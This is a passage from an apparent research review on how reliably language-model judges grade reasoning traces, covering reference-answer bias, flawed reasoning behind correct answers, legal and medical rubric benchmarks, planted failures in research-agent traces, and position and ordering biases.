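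The false answer even led judges to pass traces whose errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a judge correctly identified the first error when it had no reference answer. It passed the same trace in 98 of those cases (55%) when given the matching false answer, compared with only two when given the true answer.

The second experiment used 50 traces whose reasoning annotators considered sound. The judges received a wrong answer, taken from another model's attempt at the same question, and were told it was correct. They flagged the traces 58.0 percentage points more often than when given the correct answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge claimed to find an error in a step before the conclusion.

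Stronger judges were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of flawed traces without a reference answer and 19.2% with a matching false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

The judge had some reason to trust the supplied answer, since the prompt said it was correct. If it were correct, a mismatch would prove that something in the trace was wrong. But the experiments show that a judge's verdict on the reasoning can depend heavily on information that isn't in the reasoning. A similar problem occurs in practice because answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the judge is likely to approve its reasoning.

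*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that, in question answering, judges often failed to follow a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Perhaps judges rely on the reference when a problem is too hard for them and override it when they are confident. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it.

### How common are right answers with wrong reasoning?

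If traces with right answers but bad reasoning are rare, a judge can miss all of them and still be useful. Yeadon and colleagues found 24, which is 10% of their 237 traces and 16% of the 154 with right answers.

Most of the errors did not affect the answer. Eight occurred during exploration or were explicitly corrected later, seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were calculation errors that happened not to change the result. In one trace, the same wrong factor appeared in two parts of a calculation and cancelled out.

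Only two traces, under 1% of the total, reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because it interpreted the question as being about amplitude, which also falls. The true number of such traces could be higher, because the annotators knew the reference answers and may have been more likely to overlook subtle errors in right-answer traces.

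Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers came with flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The selection makes these rates much higher than they would be on ordinary problems, but the results show that flawed reasoning behind correct answers is not limited to small models.

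Mang and colleagues found six kinds of flaw in the small model's solutions. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another was numerical coincidence, as when a solver "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. In what they call a "miracle step", the correct result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

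Memorisation may explain some miracle steps. When the small model had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems on which it had produced a miracle step. The share was 63% for problems on which its reasoning had other flaws. This correlation doesn't prove memorisation, because some of these answers may be easier to guess.

Repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a small model trained on final answers reached the correct answer at least once for about 58% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. It reached the correct answer with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged sound for only 26.7% of all the problems. Rewarding the model for meeting a rubric about its reasoning raised that share to 62.6%.

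Evidence from visual puzzles is harder to interpret. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 evaluations on ConceptARC, a benchmark where the solver infers a rule from a few examples of changed grids. That figure also includes sound reasoning that led to a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how often right answers come with bad reasoning. A judge model assessed the reasoning, and its errors could create false mismatches. Even if the reasoning always matched the answer, a judge that was wrong 20% of the time would report a mismatch in 20% of cases.

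In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), people assessed the rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles. Many rules worked on the examples but did not use the idea the puzzle's designers intended. For one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least common colours by their numerical codes and took the one with the second smallest code, which gave the right output. Beger and colleagues do not count such a rule as an error, because it correctly describes the examples. A study that counted such rules as errors would report many more cases of wrong reasoning.

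### When the reasoning hides a wrong answer

Conversely, a persuasive trace can make a judge accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges had no reference answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted, calculated from the published rates.

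| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: answer only | Qwen3-8B's answers: with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning written by Qwen3-8B misled the weak judge but helped two of the stronger judges reject wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved partly because it rejected more answers overall, with the share of right answers it rejected also rising from 9% to 44%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all four judges, possibly because it was more plausible and better organised.

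On a set of competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, showing the judge the reasoning lowered its agreement with the true labels. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 80.0% to 56.4%. On school mathematics, GPT-4o's agreement on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers rose from 66.4% to 95.0% when it saw the reasoning, but 95.6% of those answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have done slightly better.

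Tu and colleagues then tested how much the judges relied on the way a trace reads. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. Putting the statements at the start cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, while putting them at the end cut it only to 39.2%. The statements didn't affect whether the answer was right, so the judge was responding partly to how coherent the trace seemed.

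These judges are now old, and they had to give a verdict immediately, without writing any reasoning first. A judge that checked the claims first might be harder to mislead. But newer work on judges that assess answers about images points to the same risk. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that, when the image, question and answer were held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much as text written deliberately to persuade.

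## How well do judges grade reasoning in law, medicine and research?

Outside mathematics, a judge has to accept more than one sound line of reasoning and look for different kinds of error. A legal analysis with no false statements can still be poor because it skips the issue that decides the case. Judges already struggle to notice missing steps in mathematics, even though the remaining steps give some clue to what is absent. A research report can also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim.

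Experts also disagree about what a good answer should contain. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers used each rubric to rank the same ten AI outputs. The median Kendall's tau between two clinicians' rankings was 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the experiment. Tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, so two clinicians' rubrics typically put between a fifth and a third of the pairs of outputs in opposite orders.

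### Court judgments as rubrics

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a set of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases that draws on the expert analysis in court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the plaintiff's claim at the top and the arguments it depends on below, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue for payment after a death. They must show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or had a pre-existing condition.

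The model under test reads the facts and the claim, then predicts the court's order and explains why. For each issue, the judge checks whether the trace raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. The correct final order earns 5 points out of 10. If there are N issues below the top one, raising an issue earns 2/N points and deciding it correctly earns another 3/N. For example, a trace that gets the order right, raises two of four such issues and decides one of them correctly scores 5 + 2 × (2/4) + 3 × (1/4) = 6.75.

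Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups that could not communicate, checked 300 issues in traces from 44 cases. Together they spent under 13 hours on this. The two groups' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Ten language models then judged the same traces. The GPT and Gemini judges reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while Gemma 3 12B reached 0.53 and Gemma 3 4B only 0.20, so the judge must be a capable model even when the rubric is detailed. When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it was usually too lenient. It gave credit for legal concepts that resembled the right one but were legally distinct.

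These figures may overstate agreement about the reasoning, because half the points depend on the final order. Lee and colleagues' version of alpha squares the difference between two scores, so a five-point disagreement about the order counts 25 times as much as a one-point disagreement about the issues. Two graders who agreed about the orders but little else could therefore have a fairly high alpha.

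Lee and colleagues also compared the issue trees with a coarser rubric, under which judges marked the whole trace from 0 to 10. The rubric described what earns 0, 3, 7 and 10, and judges had the full text of the court's judgment for reference. All ten judges agreed with one another more when they used the issue trees, probably because small, specific questions leave less room for a judge's own standards. In Gonzalez and colleagues' tests on university proofs, a stricter rubric barely changed those standards. The five-point check on the final order could also account for some of the increase in agreement. But the comparison doesn't show that the judges came closer to the lawyers.

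LEGIT leaves out much of the law in which several conclusions are defensible. Lee and colleagues excluded cases where the outcome depends on a court's discretion, such as those about damages or shares of negligence. They also did not grade citations, because courts cite different precedents for the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers cited for one rule about fraudulent transfers, but each judgment cited only one or two. Traces that cited an equally good precedent would have failed a rubric that copied the citations from one judgment.

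A small model trained with the score as its reward predicted more final orders correctly and decided more issues correctly, but it raised fewer issues. Raising an issue and getting it wrong still earns the 2/N points, so the scoring rule doesn't directly penalize it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid uncertain issues because a mistake on one tends to cause errors in the conclusions that depend on it.

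### Expert-written reasoning in medicine

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions for which ten medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether a model's reasoning trace, taken as a whole, supports each expert step. The score is the share of expert steps supported, so the trace doesn't have to match the experts' reasoning in order or length.

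In an example from Zhou and colleagues' preprint, a patient develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke, and the task is to name the microbe that probably caused it. The expert reasoning has three steps: the blood count and fever suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught it in hospital, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. Llama 3.3 70B's response included the first two steps but named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and scored 2/3.

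Zhou and colleagues also ran the judge without the expert steps, so it had to estimate how many steps the question needed and how many the trace contained. The table compares both versions with experts' grades of traces from 12 models.

| | Experts | Judge with expert steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the models' average scores | 0.45–0.76 | 0.48–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Correlation with experts on single traces | – | 0.68–0.87 | 0.01–0.27 |
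| Kendall's tau with experts' ranking of models | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Without the expert steps, the judge gave nearly every trace a high score, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so a stronger judge might need the steps less. Weaker judges did badly even with the steps. Three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored a set of traces at 0.70 to 0.89 on average, while larger judges scored the same set at 0.52 to 0.55.

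The published error rates imply that the judge also gave credit for roughly a sixth of the steps that experts found missing from Med42-70B's traces, and about a third of those missing from MedGemma-27B's. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and then rejected.

The ten experts who wrote the reference reasoning also graded the traces. The results therefore show that the judge can apply a rubric much as the people who wrote it do, but other physicians might have looked for different steps.

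Counting steps may also favor longer traces. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score, although it answered only 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for OpenAI's o3. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of medical reasoning. But o3 may have scored lower because its traces left out seemingly obvious steps.

#### A test with independent physicians

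*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated grader with three physicians who had not written its rubrics. Other physicians had written them by breaking each expected answer into small criteria and linking every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. The comparison covered 1,296 decisions about whether one model's interpretations of laboratory reports met these criteria.

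The grader had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 with the physicians' majority verdict. The physicians averaged 0.81 when the researchers compared each with a reference based on the other two. Agreement was lowest on whether the model had correctly applied the evidence to the patient. The kappa there was 0.70 for the grader and 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians, so scores on this criterion are less certain whether the grader or a physician assigns them.

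When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more or less detail, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can contain more useful reasoning.

The rubrics could also penalise good answers. They relied mainly on Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on equivalent international guidance might have received no credit. Many criteria required the model to name a source, although the prompt had not asked for one.

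#### Results for separate criteria

In other medical studies, judges graded answers and clinical documents instead of reasoning traces, and agreement depended heavily on the criterion. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* tested a judge on answers to questions about eye conditions. The judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more than a junior doctor did on accuracy (kappa 0.79 versus 0.66), but less on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57). *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

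Choosing a judge by its overall agreement with experts can rule out the one that catches the most errors. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on German clinical documents. When the models looked for clinical errors in letters to cancer patients, their sensitivity ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge that caught 90% of the errors had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale where the median was about 0.84. All six models also favoured model-written summaries over human-written ones.

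### Planted failures in research agents

A deep research agent searches over many steps and then writes a report with citations. Kuroki and colleagues' benchmark of planned chemistry experiments had a fixed list of mechanisms to check against, but an open-ended research question has no such list. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore planted failures in agents' existing traces and reports. A language model edited one step of a trace or one passage of a report, and two annotators confirmed that the edit introduced the intended failure and no other major one. The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and altered versions.

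The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds if the original gets the higher score. The table shows how often six of the 14 judges succeeded when they graded whole traces and reports.

| Judge | Reasoning (140 pairs) | Tool use (132 pairs) | Final report (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
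| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest rates among the 14 judges were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. The rates for reasoning and reports can fall below the 50% expected from chance because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B must have scored most of the reasoning pairs as ties, since even random scores would have put some originals ahead. The judges scored each whole trace from 1 to 5 on four general criteria, such as coherence and agreement with the evidence, so one bad step in a long trace could easily leave every score unchanged.

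Judges were worst at checking claims against evidence. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37% of those where a claim had no support in the retrieved sources or cited a source that did not support it. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge on these failures, caught 52%. No judge caught more than 38% of the cases where the reasoning ignored relevant evidence or invented some. One altered trace about tax rates contains an invented Congressional Budget Office finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal rate. The claim is plausible, so a judge can recognise it as invented only by checking what the agent retrieved.

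Some of the misses are defensible. One edit changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a judge could reasonably not change a long report's marks over one grammatical error. Other edits are just as small but more serious, such as replacing "selenate" with "selenite" in a claim about fertiliser.

Judges did much better when they graded smaller pieces. GPT-5.4 detected 55.7% of reasoning failures when it graded a single step after reading the steps before it, up from 37.1% when it graded the whole text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. These gains probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, where nobody knows which step to examine and grading every step creates more chances for false alarms. Grading the whole text still worked better for failures that depend on context, such as a report that drifts off topic or an agent that summarises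 its results without noticing what is missing.

### What each design supports

LEGIT and MedThink-Bench give the judge an expert's account of what a good analysis contains, while judges in REFLECT have to work out what is wrong from general criteria alone. This probably explains much of the difference in their results, although correlations and detection rates are not directly comparable. The results on olympiad proofs fit this explanation, since most of the stronger judges agreed more closely with experts when they had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

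LEGIT supports using a strong judge to compare models' analyses of cases whose outcome the law determines. Evaluations of reasoning should report the issue scores separately from the score for the final order. MedThink-Bench supports ranking models by how much of the experts' reasoning they reproduce. It is weaker evidence for using a judge to accept or reject a single trace, because the judge gave credit for many steps that experts found missing.

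Neither scoring rule penalizes an error that the experts did not anticipate. A trace could include all three points from the pneumonia example, then advise against antibiotics, and still score 3/3. Zhao and colleagues list dangerous errors for each case, such as altering a laboratory value, and give no points to an answer that contains one, but this catches only the listed errors. A rubric can also miss a sound argument that its writers did not consider, as with the international guidelines.

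REFLECT tests whether judges notice damage without a list of what to look for, and its results are a good reason not to rely on a general quality score to catch isolated failures. However, it compares only two versions of the same work, so it can't show how often a judge would fail a sound trace. A researcher could also use its method to help test an expert rubric, by taking a trace that satisfies every item, planting a serious error that no item mentions, and seeing whether the grade falls.

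## Does the order in which traces are shown change the grade?

A judge's grade can depend on how its prompt is arranged as well as on the quality of the trace. This arrangement includes which of two traces comes first, the order of traces in a list or batch, the order of criteria and score options in a rubric, and whether the judge explains its grade before or after giving it. The best-studied of these effects is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a trace because of where it appears. Most of the evidence comes from tests on chatbot answers, summaries and other short texts, and only a few researchers have studied order effects on reasoning traces.

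### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise grading

The three grading formats differ greatly in cost. The table shows what it takes to grade ten traces once.

| Format | Judge calls | Traces read in total | Where order can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10 | 10 | Rubric |
| Pairwise, one order | 45 | 90 | Rubric, position in the pair |
| Pairwise, both orders | 90 | 180 | Rubric, position in the pair |
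| Listwise | 1 | 10 | Rubric, position in the list |

Pointwise grading rules out position bias between traces, because the judge sees only one at a time. But without a direct comparison, the judge may give a good trace and a worse one the same score. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, measured how much accuracy judges lose by grading this way. They turned experiments from published machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,050 words, then planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each, typically changing 2% of the text. On 1,000 of these pairs, every judge was less accurate when it scored the proposals separately than when it compared them directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5, the best pointwise judge, reached 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The test probably exaggerates the advantage of direct comparison, because a judge that sees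 both nearly identical texts can find the flaw by looking at where they differ.

Pairwise grading is prone to position bias and can also produce circular preferences, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Listwise grading needs only one call, but the position of every trace can affect the result, and the prompt may become too long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) lists overlong prompts among the practical failures of judges, especially when the prompt combines outputs, references and rubrics.

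### A model of position bias

A simple model shows how position and quality combine. Give each trace a strength, s, and give the trace that appears first a bonus, b. The log-odds that A beats B, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's, are then

s_A − s_B + b if A comes first, and s_A − s_B − b if A comes second.

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance. A negative b describes a judge that favours the second trace. Suppose A is slightly better than B, with a strength gap of 0.2:

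| Bonus for being first | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 14% | 52% |

Averaging the two orders puts A ahead in every row, so swapping keeps the bias from favoring either trace. But with a bonus of 2, the average of 52% corresponds to a strength gap of only 0.08, less than half the true gap. The judge is so likely to choose whichever trace comes first that a small difference in quality barely changes how likely it is to choose each one.

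Another remedy is to show each pair once, in a random order, which takes half as many judgements per pair. This gives the same average, but the verdicts are noisier because which trace gets the bonus depends on chance. In the last row of the table, a tester who shows every pair in both orders needs about 2.4 times as many judgements as with an unbiased judge to be equally sure that A is better. A tester who shows each pair once, in a random order, needs about 5.6 times as many as with an unbiased judge.

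A judge's verdict can change when the order is swapped even if the judge has no position bias. With no bonus, the judge in the model picks A 55% of the time in either order, so its two verdicts on the pair conflict about half the time by chance. To separate position bias from random variation, a tester also has to repeat some comparisons in the same order.

### How strong is the bias in practice?

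*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found position bias in all the judges it tested, most of which favoured the first answer. The largest study since then, *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), ran 15 judges on 22 tasks, with over 150,000 evaluations, and checked whether verdicts stayed the same when the evaluation was repeated as well as when the answers were swapped. It concluded that the bias is not due to chance and that it varies considerably between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two solutions but only weakly on the length of the text. The effect of quality fits the model above, in which a large strength gap outweighs the bonus.

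Small models can be very unreliable when the order changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that guessed between A, B and a tie, with no preference for either position, would be inconsistent at most 67% of the time, so random variation alone can't explain Llama's figure.

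The direction of the bias also differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of news summaries and counted the pairs where the verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever was shown first on only one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the summary shown second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs and a much weaker preference.

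*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1. Position bias was no larger than 0.04. When the content was the same, bias towards answers with headings and bullet points ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 such pairs of answers preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73–97% of the time.

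Formatting is clearly a serious problem for these judges, but the test of position bias was easy. It used pairs of identical responses, so a judge could detect that the texts matched and declare a tie. The 2023 judges could already do that, despite their strong position bias on answers that differed. Soumik also found that some judges often changed their verdicts when the order of two different answers was swapped, and calls this position sensitivity to distinguish it from a consistent preference for one position.

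### When the two orders disagree

A common rule is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and declare a tie if its verdicts conflict. This works well if the two traces are about equally good. If one is better, the rule discards a correct verdict along with a wrong one.

Soumik tested the rule on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where human verdicts include ties, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered the accuracy of all five judges. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0%. LLMBar counts every tie as an error, so changing a wrong verdict to a tie could not improve a judge's accuracy.

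In *Tampered ML*, each pair contains a sound proposal and one with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in about 66% of single comparisons, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It was right in exactly one order for about 46% of pairs and wrong in both for about 11%. Counting conflicting verdicts as ties would therefore leave nearly half the pairs without a winner. About 80% of the remaining verdicts would be correct, compared with about 66% of single comparisons.

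Ebadian and colleagues then looked at the pairs that a judge got right in only one order, usually the one with the sound proposal first. Another model compared the judge's explanation for its correct verdict with a description of the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of these cases, which suggests that most of its correct verdicts were not lucky guesses. This evidence is limited because the two proposals differed in only one respect, so a judge that favoured the first proposal for no good reason would probably still mention that difference when explaining its choice.

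Changing the order can also lead the same judge to defend opposite conclusions. In one case, a judge criticized a proposal for excluding certain failures from a win rate when the sound version was shown first, but praised the exclusion when the order was reversed. The conflicting explanations are useful to a person who can check them, but neither is reliable on its own.

Newer models do better, with Claude Opus 5 choosing the sound proposal in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. These figures come from a set that the researchers made harder by removing many pairs that were easy for other models. Human reviewers estimated that only about 86% of the pairs were valid, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

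Instructions meant to remove a bias can create the same kind of false tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built pairs of responses with the same correct answer, one with a complete chain of reasoning and the other with a weaker chain that displayed citations. Two annotators both preferred the complete chain in 91 of 100 pairs. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations stopped the judges from rewarding them, but also led the judges to call many of these pairs ties. The judges remained at least 93% accurate when one response had a wrong answer, so a test based only on final answers would not have revealed the problem.

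Zhao, Wang and Chen call a tie correct if the responses are equivalent, reasonable if people can't separate them either, and harmful if people consistently see a difference. Testers need human labels to tell these apart, so the share of ties on pairs that experts can separate is worth measuring before adopting a tie rule. Their remedy uses one call to remove the citations while keeping the substance of the reasoning, and a second to compare the results. With it, judges chose the better response 96.5–100% of the time.

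### Correcting for position statistically

A tester can estimate the position bonus and subtract it instead of discarding conflicting verdicts. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the model above to data from many judges. Each judge gets its own position bonus and its own responsiveness, which measures how much the judge reacts to quality and multiplies the strength gap. They call this number sensitivity, which is different from the share of flawed traces that a judge catches. The model also adjusts for response length and for whether the response comes from the judge's own model family.

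Their main result is a formula for how much the judge's estimated responsiveness shrinks if the tester ignores position. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first response, minus the share on which it picks the second. When quality gaps are small, the estimate is about 1 − D² times the true value, even if every pair appears in both orders. A bonus of 2 means the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time and the second 12%. D is then 0.76 and 1 − D² is 0.42, which is why a true gap of 0.2 looked like 0.08 in the example.

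Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions and its responsiveness on another. Across 15 judges, the shrinkage predicted by the formula had a correlation of 0.99 with the shrinkage they observed. Llama 4 Scout's estimated responsiveness rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the analysis included position. A tester who drops the least responsive judges without accounting for position could therefore discard some that recognise quality but have a strong position bias.

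The correction can't help if the verdicts contain no information about quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated responsiveness was zero even after the correction.

Adding a position term to the model can also change which system ranks first. On MT-Bench, the model without the term ranked claude-v1 first, while the adjusted model ranked GPT-4 first, as human voters did. The improvement was modest, since the other four systems kept their places and the adjusted scores predicted individual human votes only slightly better. A tester with one judge and a few dozen pairs may have too little data to estimate the position bonus well, and showing the judge each pair in both orders is simpler.

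### Circular preferences

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often this fails on general instructions in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in every case. Tossing a coin for each comparison would give non-transitive preferences 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

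Position bias causes only some of these cycles. GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. This may happen because the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. With reasoning traces, for example, it might prefer A to B because A is more rigorous, B to C because B is complete, and C to A because C is easier to follow.

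Cycles matter most when a tester compares every model with one fixed baseline, because the ranking then depends on the choice of baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They also ran a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other, and fitted the strength model without the position bonus (the Bradley–Terry model) to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964 after an adjustment for length, a small gain given that 20 models need 190 match-ups instead of 19. A tournament that matches each new model against opponents of similar strength gave nearly the same ranking, and needs only about five match-ups to place a model among 20 others.

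Remedies for position bias don't always reduce cycles. Averaging both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44% but did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties made both problems worse. Both judges are old, so these results may not hold for current models.

### Lists and batches

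When a judge grades many items in one prompt, its earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

A judge that ignored order could still produce up to about 3.4 points of that difference, because each proposal occurs only once in a batch and the ones left after a good proposal are slightly worse on average. But when Li and Ding fitted a model that gives each proposal its own quality, accepting one proposal still made all three judges less likely to accept the next. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the previous three verdicts influenced each new one.

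Shuffling the batches and averaging the verdicts works well for finding the best item, because the order effects even out. It can fail when the aim is to compare two groups, such as traces from two models. Suppose both traces in group A have a quality of 0 on the log-odds scale, while group B has one trace at 3 and one at −3, which also averages 0. With no order effect, the judge accepts 50% of each group. If earlier verdicts make the judge stricter by 1 point, it accepts 27% of group A but 45% of group B. Group A loses more because both of its traces are borderline, while the judge still accepts B's good trace most of the time and already rejected its bad one almost every time.

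More shuffling doesn't remove this error. Li and Ding recommend fitting the model with order effects instead of comparing the averages. Someone who cares about the share of traces that pass rather than their average quality might still prefer the simple averages, but that share then depends partly on how the batch affected the judge.

For ranking, a balanced set of orders can be more efficient than random ones. In a Williams square, every trace appears equally often in each position and directly follows every other trace equally often. For four traces, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB achieve this in four calls. Grading each trace in a separate call avoids order effects, but it repeats the instructions and rubric in every call.

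### Rubrics and explanations

Pointwise grades can still depend on the order of the score options in the rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges on stories, summaries and chatbot responses. They rotated the five score options so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

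When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion to a different position also changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Asking for each score in a separate prompt, as Kuroki and colleagues do, avoids this effect.

When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues averaged over balanced orders of the score options instead of using one fixed order, the top-scoring of four responses changed for 15–41% of prompts. Some of those changes probably happened because responses had nearly equal scores, so any small disturbance could change the winner.

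Averaging a judge's grades over three orders improved agreement with people 70% as much as averaging over ten. Repeating one fixed order ten times improved it only 8% as much. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Averaging helped mainly judges with a strong order bias, so it makes sense to test a judge on a few orders before using several for every trace.

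The judge's own output has an order as well. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't influence it and may just justify it. Soumik compared a minimal prompt with one that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74% to 87%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 83.5%. Gemini may have gained nothing because it already reasons internally before responding. The longer prompt also asked for more analysis, so Claude's improvement may not be due to the order alone.

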